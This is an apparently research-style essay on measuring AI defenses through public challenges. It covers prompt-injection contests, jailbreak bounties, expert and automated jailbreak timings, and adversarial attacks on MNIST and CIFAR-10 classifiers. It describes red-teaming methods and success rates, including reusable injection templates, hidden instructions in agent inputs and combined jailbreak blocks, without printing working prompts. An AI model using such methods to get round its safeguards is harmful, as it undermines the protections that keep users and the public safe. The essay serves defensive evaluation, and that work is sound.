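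Each model's success rate stayed roughly constant, so its breaks rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. If attackers had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the lines would have flattened, and none did. However, Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates from the data, so a participant could score again by changing a few words in a working attack. A straight line therefore shows that a model stayed vulnerable, but not that people kept finding new ideas. For several models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found a method that others could reuse. HackMyClaw's total number of attempts was in the middle of that range.

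The 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts and of successes. The most widely applicable template, which worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, came from one person. The results could therefore have been considerably different if a few participants had not taken part.

### Thirty missing breaks

At Opus 4.5's success rate of 0.5%, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 breaks. If the attempts were independent, the chance of no breaks would be less than one in ten trillion. Luck cannot explain the gap, so the two contests must have differed in ways that affected the success rate.

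Part of the answer is that 0.5% is an average over very different tasks. If attackers had spread 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 324 each, with a 0.5% chance of success on every attempt, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, so the successes were concentrated in the easier ones. HackMyClaw had only one scenario, and in the Arena attackers never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37. Each of those 24 scenarios faced far fewer than 6,000 attempts, but they show that attackers can fail every time on one task and still break the same model on others.

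The model was also newer, and Anthropic has been training its models to resist these attacks. Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, takes HackMyClaw as a sign that such training at several companies is making attacks much harder. But for the newer model alone to make zero successes unsurprising, attacks on Opus 4.6 would have had to succeed at most a tenth as often as attacks on its predecessor, and other tests do not suggest that it was close to immune. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a May 2026 table of benchmark results, lists a 2% success rate against Opus 4.6, or one success in 50 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, which covers the same benchmark's group-chat task, shows that all 15 attacks on the model succeeded.

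That contrast also shows how much the task matters. In the Arena, Gray Swan chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's legitimate work, such as marking one email as read while sorting others. Fiu's attackers had to obtain a file that the prompt named and declared off limits. An agent can refuse every request that mentions secrets.env and still do its job, which isn't true of requests to mark an email as read.

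The prompt itself probably helped. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) reports the effect of adding a few lines that tell an agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. On one test, this reduced the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% for Reflection's own model, Beam, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for another company's model, Inkling 1T. The attack was a single fixed message, so the result shows what a short prompt can do against stock attacks, which are probably what most of Fiu's correspondents sent. An attacker who can observe how the prompt affects the agent and adapt to it is a harder test.

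The biggest differences were in feedback and effort. An average Arena participant made 585 attempts, and the most active 50 made nearly 5,000 each. An attack that worked once did not always work again, even on the same model, so someone who sends one email and gets no answer will often discard an idea that would have worked on the second try. When Gray Swan ran 276 attacks that had worked on the weaker model Qwen3 VL against Opus 4.5, none succeeded. Thousands of people could therefore fail against a strong model using tricks that had worked on older or weaker ones, and their failure would not show how well the model resists attacks developed for it.

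All these conditions changed at once, so we cannot tell from the two contests how much each contributed. The agent's growing suspicion alone could explain much of the result. If only the first 500 emails were a fair test, a success rate of 0.5% would predict 2.5 breaks, and the chance of seeing none would be about 8%. With 300 fair emails, that chance would be 22%. An organizer could separate the explanations by running Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same inbox, with a fresh agent for every email and replies for half of the attackers.

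### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has since made the Arena a recurring event. The Reflection Team lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August.

Newer models have continued to get better at resisting attacks, but some attacks still succeed. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports results from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. It covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaces an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 5.5% and 2.0%.

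However, testing a model against a collection of existing attacks tends to overstate its robustness. VentureBeat reports that when Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could adapt its attacks to Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 2.09% succeeded with them. The scenarios differ, so the fourteenfold gap between 0.5% and 7.03% is not entirely due to adaptation.

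The route of attack can matter even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the injections that an automated attacker sent directly through chat. When the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, or about 75 times as often. A developer who quoted only the lower figure, which happens to equal the upper bound from HackMyClaw's 6,000 emails, would leave out the more vulnerable route.

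### From few attempts to many

Real attackers can make far more attempts than any challenge records, so it would be useful to extrapolate. The simplest method is to assume that every attempt has the same chance *p*, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ as the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Data on Opus 4.5 show how badly this can fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks:

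| Attempts | Success rate that independence predicts | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is too high because targets differ in difficulty. Attackers break the easy ones early, so the ones that remain are harder than average. Surviving many attempts is therefore reassuring, but less so than one might hope. Based on the observed figures, about 44% of the targets that survived the first ten attempts were broken within the next 90.

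The same variation means that a defense can stop most attempts and still be likely to fail eventually. In tests of Beam, Shade attacked each scenario up to 200 times. The Reflection Team reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. For prompt injection, individual attempts seldom worked, yet the search found a working attack in most scenarios. On a different test, the Reflection Team notes that its 0.00% results mean no observed successes, not a failure rate of zero. One of those results came from 560 trials, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate.

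When every attempt has failed, predictions about future attempts depend almost entirely on prior assumptions. Suppose that before HackMyClaw every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely. After 6,000 independent failures, the chance of at least one success is 50% in the next 6,000 attempts and 91% in the next 60,000. Someone who initially gave a substantial probability to the agent being unbreakable would get much lower figures from the same data.

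A better forecast needs more information than a list of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, even when that probability is tiny. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which allowed the researchers to forecast harmful responses at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. Two emails that both failed may have had very different chances of success, such as one in a billion and one in fifty. An organizer with HackMyClaw's emails could look for the second kind by sending each email many times, each time to a fresh copy of the agent. The forecast would still apply only to more emails of the same sort, not to those from an attacker who studies the agent and improves an attack step by step.

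## The number, skill and motives of the attackers

Sponsors who do not count attempts usually count people or hours. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outsiders in its bounty program tested the model for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. Schneier warned against taking that kind of total at face value. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so the finding does not contradict Anthropic's result, but it is a reason not to treat 1,000 hours without a break as an estimate of how long a break would take.

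### Why people and hours do not add up

Suppose that breaking a certain defense takes one particular idea, which would occur to one casual visitor in 1,000. If 500 visitors think independently, the chance that at least one has the idea is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. A single expert with a 50% chance of having the idea is more likely to find it than all 500 visitors together, and it would take 693 visitors to match that expert. The real number would be higher, because visitors read the same forums and copy the same tricks. If the idea depends on knowledge that no visitor has, adding more visitors without that knowledge would not help.

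The total hours spent on a challenge can be misleading, because some attacks take a long stretch of work by one person. If an attack takes seven hours to develop, 1,000 people who each give up after an hour will spend 1,000 hours without finding it. Most bounties keep entrants' work separate, but their hours would add up better if they could build on each other's failures, as in the bird-or-bicycle proposal, where the organizers publish every attack weekly.

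In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured how much skill matters when attackers use the same materials. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

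| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert's combination was therefore about 12 times as likely to work as a random one against Grok and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. A sponsor who reported only the total number of combinations would hide this difference.

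Expert combinations succeeded more often than random ones, but the two sets of success rates were closely correlated across models and areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the experts did not find a different kind of weakness. Their advantage was mostly knowing which blocks to leave out. A large enough crowd can therefore replace an expert against a weak defense, although it wastes more effort. This is much less clear for a strong defense, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and random combinations cannot produce a technique that is missing from the pool.

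### How long experts take

AISI measures a safeguard by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It has been testing frontier models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tried to break. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions with about the same accuracy as similar models without safeguards.

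The most widely quoted result compares two unnamed models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Part of this increase arose because the expert could find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the first attack. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can search the internet, but it does not show that the research became 40 times harder. Once somebody publishes the second attack, the next person may need only ten minutes, unless the developer has fixed the flaw.

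In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls expert time a rough metric and gives more examples of how much it varies. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
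| Same model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A model can therefore survive an honest challenge on biological questions even though an expert could break it in ten minutes on another subject. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen conversations. More capable models were only slightly more robust, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan.

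The figures from 2026 do not show another 40-fold increase. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's findings, adds that the jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking ability, and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI had reported. These results all concern cyber misuse, so they cannot extend the biological comparison, and safeguards against biological misuse may have kept improving.

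GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's July tests. OpenAI had repaired the flaws AISI reported, which may have helped. Even so, a safeguard that a handful of experts had broken in every round withstood every attack in a large fixed set.

AISI's record also affects the earlier calculations, which started with a 90% chance that an attack exists. For a language model safeguard, that now looks too low.

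### What a prize buys

Schneier's third objection to cracking contests in the 1998 essay was that prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, or two weeks, which Schneier considered too short even to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize "might be worth a look", and $1 million would start to be interesting, but few companies could afford that much.

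These figures assume that the analyst wins. Suppose an attacker's time costs *c* dollars an hour and an attempt takes *h* hours. The prize is *R*, and the attacker has a chance *s* of finding a break, a chance *f* of being the first to report it and a chance *p* that the sponsor accepts the entry and pays. Somebody who works only for money will try if

*c* × *h* < *s* × *f* × *p* × *R*

OpenAI offered a prize of $25,000 for GPT-5.5. At $250 an hour, which is twice Schneier's rate and roughly allows for inflation, that would cover 100 hours of work for someone certain to win. A 10% chance of finding a break reduces this to ten hours. If the attacker also has a 50% chance of being first and a 90% chance of being paid, the expected payment falls to $1,125, which covers four and a half hours. AISI's expert needed more than seven hours to break the stronger of the two models in its biological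 comparison. A professional who expected these odds would not have started, and the prize would have gone unclaimed whether or not the safeguard was effective.

Schechter reads an unclaimed reward as a lower bound on the cost to break, which reverses this calculation. If an attempt costs *c* × *h* and succeeds with probability *s*, the expected cost of a break is *c* × *h* / *s*. In the example, the attacker compares that cost with *f* × *p* × *R*, the value of the reward after the risks of coming second or going unpaid. An unclaimed $25,000 then supports a bound of only $11,250, or 45 hours of skilled work.

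Even the lower figure holds only if skilled attackers know about the offer, expect payment and have no better buyer. They may never hear of a small prize announced on one website. Schechter assumes that the reward exceeds anything a criminal would pay, and argues that developers should accept anonymous reports so that anyone who can buy a flaw cheaply elsewhere can resell it to them. A bounty that makes entrants apply by name and sign a nondisclosure agreement does not allow this anonymous resale.

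The bound also depends on attackers judging their own chances accurately. Someone who has a 20% chance of success but believes it is 2% will not enter, and the bound will then reflect what attackers believed about the defense rather than its actual strength. Attackers are likely to make such mistakes with new kinds of safeguard.

Schechter suggests raising the reward over time to estimate the cost of finding a flaw. The person who can find one most cheaply would like to wait for a higher reward but cannot wait long, since somebody else may find it first. The reward on offer when someone reports a flaw therefore gives an estimate of that cost. Ozment treats this scheme as an auction and uses auction theory to improve it, but also identifies fundamental problems with it.

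In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, Lie and Satyanarayanan answer Schneier more directly. They agree that companies run bad contests but think an independent organization could run good ones. It would audit a product, offer the public a reward for breaking it within a set period and, if nobody won, certify the size of the reward and the length of the challenge. Customers could then compare products tested under similar rules. The vendor would pay a fee smaller than the reward, and the organization would cover its losses as an insurer does.

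This would make payment more credible and help attackers hear about the offer, but the reward would still not directly measure the defense's strength, as Lie and Satyanarayanan acknowledge. They doubt that surviving for ten months shows ten times the security of surviving for one, or that a $1 million prize attracts only ten times as many attackers as a $100,000 prize. They think game theory should be used to work out the real relationship.

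The arithmetic also leaves out people who do not work for the money. The $40,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition came to about 15 cents per attempt. At $250 an hour, the prizes would have bought about 20 minutes of each participant's time, yet the average participant made hundreds of attempts. Enthusiasts may therefore attack a defense much harder than the prize justifies, which makes its survival more impressive. But a sponsor cannot assume that they will, and their interest may have little to do with how dangerous a flaw in the defense would be.

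A tester who records its own spending can avoid some of these difficulties. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak for every $58 it spent on Grok 4.5. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same method would need to spend more than $14,000. An unclaimed $14,000 prize would provide evidence about every method the rules allow, but only if the right people had tried. FAR.AI knows what it tried, so its estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about strangers' motives. However, the estimate applies only to FAR.AI's toolkit, and an attacker with a better method might spend much less.

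### Attackers who keep quiet

All these bounds hold only if a successful attacker comes forward. Lie and Satyanarayanan expect this because a finder who waits may lose the reward to a rival. That argument is persuasive for easy attacks. If five people each find an attack and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that the sponsor hears from at least one is 97%. The chance falls to 50% if only one person finds it, and that person has little reason to fear a rival. The attacks that are hardest to find are therefore the most likely to go unreported. Competition also makes skilled people less willing to start, because someone else may win the reward first.

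Surviving a challenge is much weaker evidence for a defense if people who find attacks don't always report them. Suppose a defense has a 90% chance of being breakable, and the challenge has an 80% chance of leading somebody to an attack if one exists. If finders always report, survival lowers the probability that the defense is breakable from 90% to 64%. If half of them stay silent, the chance of a reported attack on a breakable defense falls to 40%, and survival lowers the probability only to 84%.

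Businesses that collect jailbreaks, as well as criminals, may keep an attack private. 0DIN, a company that sells information about AI vulnerabilities, says that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalog worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release, and that it would have found more if Anthropic had not suspended access. 0DIN has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, and a working jailbreak is not necessarily a universal one. But if the claim is even partly right, people outside Anthropic's bounty program already had methods that worked on the model when it was released. Bounty hunters' reports would not have included those methods.

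Accepting every announcement of a break would be the opposite mistake. Within days of Fable 5's release, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass that used several AI agents working together, according to HEAL Security. SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's reply to a researcher who had shared examples of a claimed jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content. Anthropic also had an interest in these conclusions, and outsiders could not easily check them.

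A claim to have broken a defense is hardest to judge when the finder withholds the method, because nobody else can test it. The finder may have good reason to withhold it, since publishing a universal jailbreak would help people who want to misuse the model. For a similar problem, Schechter proposes that a trusted third party check the flaw when a company has bought one in a competitor's product and wants to prove that it exists without revealing it. For a jailbreak, the third party could choose new forbidden questions, watch the finder obtain the answers, and publish only the result. A demonstrated break would settle the matter, but until there is a check like this, a withheld jailbreak should only lower confidence in the defense, by an amount that depends on the finder's record.

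### AI systems as attackers

A defense may survive a public challenge because human attackers get bored or because their time is expensive. Neither would protect it from automated attacks.

In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues class it among the methods that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses, and they excluded these methods from their own tests. Developers also use automated attackers. OpenAI says it used universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated testing to strengthen the safeguards around GPT-5.6. In June 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* described a study in which an attacker model used four families of jailbreak on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, across 7,826 harmful requests.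 By comparison, Anthropic's first classifier bounty had ten questions.

These tools change what an unclaimed prize shows. In the earlier example, $11,250 represented 45 hours of work at $250 an hour. If an AI system could do the equivalent of an hour's expert work for $5, a figure invented for illustration, the same attack would cost $225. The number of hours might still be right, but a developer who had announced that a break costs at least $11,250 would be wrong by a factor of 50. An AI system may be unable to do some of the work at any price, but any dollar estimate based on human attackers assumes that a human has to do the work.

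The number of participants is also an unreliable measure of how strongly a challenge tests a defense. One entrant with a team of agents can submit more attempts than everyone else combined, and an entrant with no special skill can run a method that an expert has automated. Two challenges with 500 participants each, one from 2024 and one from 2026, may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they test a defense.

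Developers can also train their models against automated attackers before giving anyone else access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attacker called GPT-Red, which learns to produce prompt injections and jailbreaks. When GPT-Red hid instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the lower rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower because some targets are harder than others, but an automated attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts.

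OpenAI takes this into account in a separate jailbreak test, in which attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their approach as it responds. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also uses attackers that played no part in training, because a model might learn to resist only the habits of the attackers it trained against. Astra did better than earlier models against these unfamiliar attackers as well. However, they still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so they may miss the same weaknesses that OpenAI's staff would miss. The test also leaves out the classifiers that protect the public version, so it gives little evidence of how hard the whole system is to break.

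A defense that withstands automated attacks may not withstand human attackers, as GPT-5.6's failures against AISI's experts suggest. The most dangerous attacker is probably an expert who uses automated tools. These tools also make AISI's measurements harder to compare over time, because seven hours of an expert's work in 2025 and six hours in 2026 may involve very different amounts of computing. Testers who want to track the strength of safeguards will have to record the tools' work as well as the expert's, including the number and cost of queries.

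## Four years of attacks on two image classifiers

Developers of language models keep changing their safeguards, so few attackers get to work on the same target for years. Two image classifiers from 2017 are an exception. Mądry and colleagues challenged other researchers to fool them, later released both networks for anyone to download, and scored every attack on a given network on the same 10,000 test images. One classifier reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the other sorts small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

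### Training on attacks

Mądry and colleagues produced both classifiers by adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has already altered. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst error an attacker can cause on an image x. For the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this error small on average across images (E denotes the average).

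Solving the inner problem exactly at every training step would take far too long, so they approximated it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the perturbation bound and calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the bound, and repeats. Training used 40 steps of 0.01 for the digits and seven steps of 2 for the photographs. After each attack, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to label the altered images correctly, and PGD then attacks the adjusted network.

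An attacker may change each pixel of a digit by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel of a photograph may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on the digits' scale. The bound for digits can be about ten times larger because the digit images are mostly pure black and white. It could not be much larger than 0.3, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

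Before inviting anyone else, Mądry and colleagues attacked the networks themselves. The digit classifier labeled 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% after their strongest white-box attack. The photograph classifier scored 87.3% and 45.8%, a result they called far from satisfactory. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better than PGD. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, it ended at almost the same loss every time. They conceded that there might be a few points with much higher loss that PGD would seldom find.

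### Secret weights and a published hash

Both challenges opened in the summer of 2017 with a black-box stage. Mądry and colleagues published the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. They also published a hash of each weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. After the weights were released, attackers could compute the hash and confirm that the organizers had not swapped in a different network during the contest.

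To enter, an attacker emailed altered versions of all 10,000 test images. The organizers checked that no pixel had changed by more than the allowed amount, ran the secret network on the images, and replied with the label it gave each one. Most attackers therefore altered the images to fool a substitute model, such as their own copy of the network, and submitted the results.

The organizers started the MNIST leaderboard with a few standard attacks, the best of which left the classifier with 96.08% accuracy. A day later Florian Tramèr reduced this to 94.36%, and the following week to 93.54% with an attack on three separately trained copies. In September an entry called AdvGAN, which trains one neural network to produce images that fool another, lowered it to 92.76%. That was still the best black-box score when this stage closed on October 15.

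These three entries, plus an anonymous one that did worse than the organizers' best attack, are the only outside results on the black-box leaderboard. The organizers promised a place only to attacks that took the lead and said they might add novel ones that did not, so more people may have tried without being listed. But the visible evidence that the digit classifier survived in 2017 consists of four entries from three submitters over three and a half months.

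The CIFAR-10 black-box leaderboard lists no attacks from outsiders. Mądry and colleagues added its best attack themselves on July 12, 2017. That attack reduced accuracy to 63.39% and was still in first place when they stopped accepting black-box entries on December 10.

### What changed when the weights came out

On the day the black-box stage closed, the organizers released the CIFAR-10 weights and posted the results of some standard white-box attacks. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 47.04%. The first-place black-box attack had also used PGD, but on a copy of the network. A similar attack on the released weights fooled the classifier on 1,635 more images.

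All of those altered images would have been valid entries in the black-box stage, because its rules limited only how much each pixel could change. The classifier's accuracy under the worst allowed changes had therefore been below 47.04% all along. For five months, attackers without the weights had either failed to find these images or not looked for them.

The paper by Mądry and colleagues already reported 45.8% accuracy under a white-box attack, so its readers would not have been misled. But a less open sponsor could have kept the weights secret and truthfully announced that no outsider had reduced accuracy below 63%. A reader might well have concluded that the classifier gets most images right even under attack, which was false. This stage of the challenge was very unlikely to expose that error.

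If a defense survives attacks by people without access to the model, that can still support the narrower claim that it resists attackers who will never have access. This claim needs evidence that such attackers tried, and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard provides very little. The claim also stops being useful if someone steals or leaks the weights, or trains a closer copy of the model.

Access to the weights made less difference for MNIST. The organizers released them on October 19 and opened a white-box leaderboard on November 6 with a PGD attack that left 89.62% accuracy, or 314 fewer correctly classified images than AdvGAN left. That attack used 100 steps and 50 random starting points for each image. With a single starting point, PGD left 92.52%, only slightly lower than the best black-box entry, so access to the weights was of limited use to an attacker who ran PGD only once.

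### The last 162 images

The white-box leaderboard for MNIST stayed open until May 2022. Nine submitters made 12 entries, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.62% to 88.00%, or by 162 images in 10,000. These are some of the leading scores:

| Date | Submitter | Accuracy left | Images gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Organizers | 89.62% | |
| May 2018 | Samarth Gupta | 88.85% | 77 |
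| August 2018 | Tianhang Zheng | 88.79% | 6 |
| February 2019 | Shiqi Wang | 88.42% | 37 |
| February 2020 | Tianhang Zheng | 88.06% | 36 |
| October 2020 | Chen Wan | 88.04% | 2 |
| August 2021 | Siyuan Yi | 88.00% | 4 |

(The leaderboard dates Zheng's score of 88.06% to February 29, 2019, a day that did not exist. The year was almost certainly 2020, because a score of 88.36% could still take first place in August 2019.)

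A team at DeepMind submitted the attack that reached that 88.36%. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) also tuned ordinary PGD carefully. With the same 100 steps and 50 starting points as the organizers, better settings alone reduced accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 starting points, accuracy fell to 88.21%. An attack that already existed in 2017 could therefore have found 141 of the 162 images, given careful tuning and 360 times as much computation, and four years of new methods added only the other 21.

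This result gives some support to the conjecture that PGD is about as good as gradient-based attacks get. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) had rejected the conjecture after combining gradients with a method that calculates how far a network's outputs can move within a region. On three MNIST networks, this interval attack improved on PGD by an average of 47% in relative terms. It also led the challenge for a while with 88.42%, but Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD then did slightly better on the same network. PGD with its usual settings was clearly not the strongest gradient-based attack, but it came close when given good settings and a lot of computing.

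White-box attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier followed a similar course. Running PGD from ten starting points instead of one reduced accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%. Zheng reached 44.71% in August 2018, and Gowal and colleagues reached 44.03% a year later. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, then reached 44.00% with an attack that first pushes the image in a direction that changes the network's outputs, so that different runs explore different mistakes. It needed about 3,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with 180,000 for Gowal and colleagues' attack. This much more efficient search fooled the classifier on only three more images, which suggests that few vulnerable images are left, at least for attacks of this type.

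### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The leaderboards count an image as a success for the defense whenever an attack fails on it, so their scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues give an example of how PGD can miss an error. Suppose an attacker can change a single number, and lowering it far enough makes the classifier choose the wrong label. Raising it also makes the classifier less sure of the right label, but never enough to change the answer. PGD moves in whichever direction increases the loss from where it starts. From half of the starting points, it raises the number, so two random starts find the error 75% of the time. In a harder version, two starts succeed only 25% of the time. Their own attack, MultiTargeted, aims at each wrong label in turn and finds the error every time in both versions.

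The same problem occurs in real networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an eight that still looked safe after 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points. An exact solver then found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

Exact solvers work because networks like these consist mostly of simple units. A typical unit is on when its input is positive, and passes that input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and it is easy to check whether any wrong label can score highest. Most units stay on or stay off under all the allowed changes to one image. The solver has to try both possibilities for the rest, although it can rule out many combinations without checking each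 one. It either finds an altered image that fools the network or proves that none exists.

### How close attacks come to the truth

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver to find the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units, because larger ones took too long to check. On the version with adversarial training, a strong gradient-based attack found changes that were about 12% larger than necessary on average. In some cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, and starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much.

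They also tested adversarial training. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions of the network, training raised the smallest change that fooled the network from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those cases, it made the network slightly easier to fool. No future attack can undo this result for these cases, a guarantee that no leaderboard can provide. But the result covers only ten source images and a tiny network.

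An attack that overshoots by 12% misses only the images for which the smallest change that fools the network is just under the bound. For example, if a change of 0.165 would fool the network but the smallest change the attack finds is 0.18, the attack fails under a bound of 0.17 and succeeds under a bound of 0.2. The more such images there are, the more the score overstates robustness.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured this directly in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. For several small networks, their faster solver determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within a given bound, and they compared its results with PGD's. The networks in the following table share one design, but each was trained for its own bound with a method that makes robustness easier to prove. The errors include images the network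 misclassifies without any attack.

| Perturbation bound | Errors PGD found | True errors | Share of true errors PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest bound but almost ten percentage points too high at the largest. Tjeng and colleagues confirmed that PGD was much more likely to miss a vulnerable image if the smallest change that would fool the classifier was close to the bound.

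The third row uses the same bound as the MNIST challenge, so the two can be roughly compared. In the challenge, the organizers' PGD attack of November 2017 missed at least 162 of the 1,200 errors that the leading attack of 2021 found, or 13.5%. That is close to the 12% in the table, though this could be a coincidence, since the networks differ in size and training. If PGD performs similarly on both networks, later attackers in the challenge have already found most of the errors it missed.

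Nobody could check the challenge network by running the exact solver on it. Tjeng and colleagues ran the solver on a smaller network with adversarial training, at a bound of only 0.1. It took over two minutes per image on average and timed out on about 3% of the images, so they could only place the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%. On a network of the same size trained the other way, it took 3.5 seconds per image. The difference in time came mainly from the number of units that could be either on or off, which averaged 546 in the first network and 121 in the second. The challenge network has twice as many filters in each of its two convolutional layers as these networks, and about ten times as many units in its last hidden layer.

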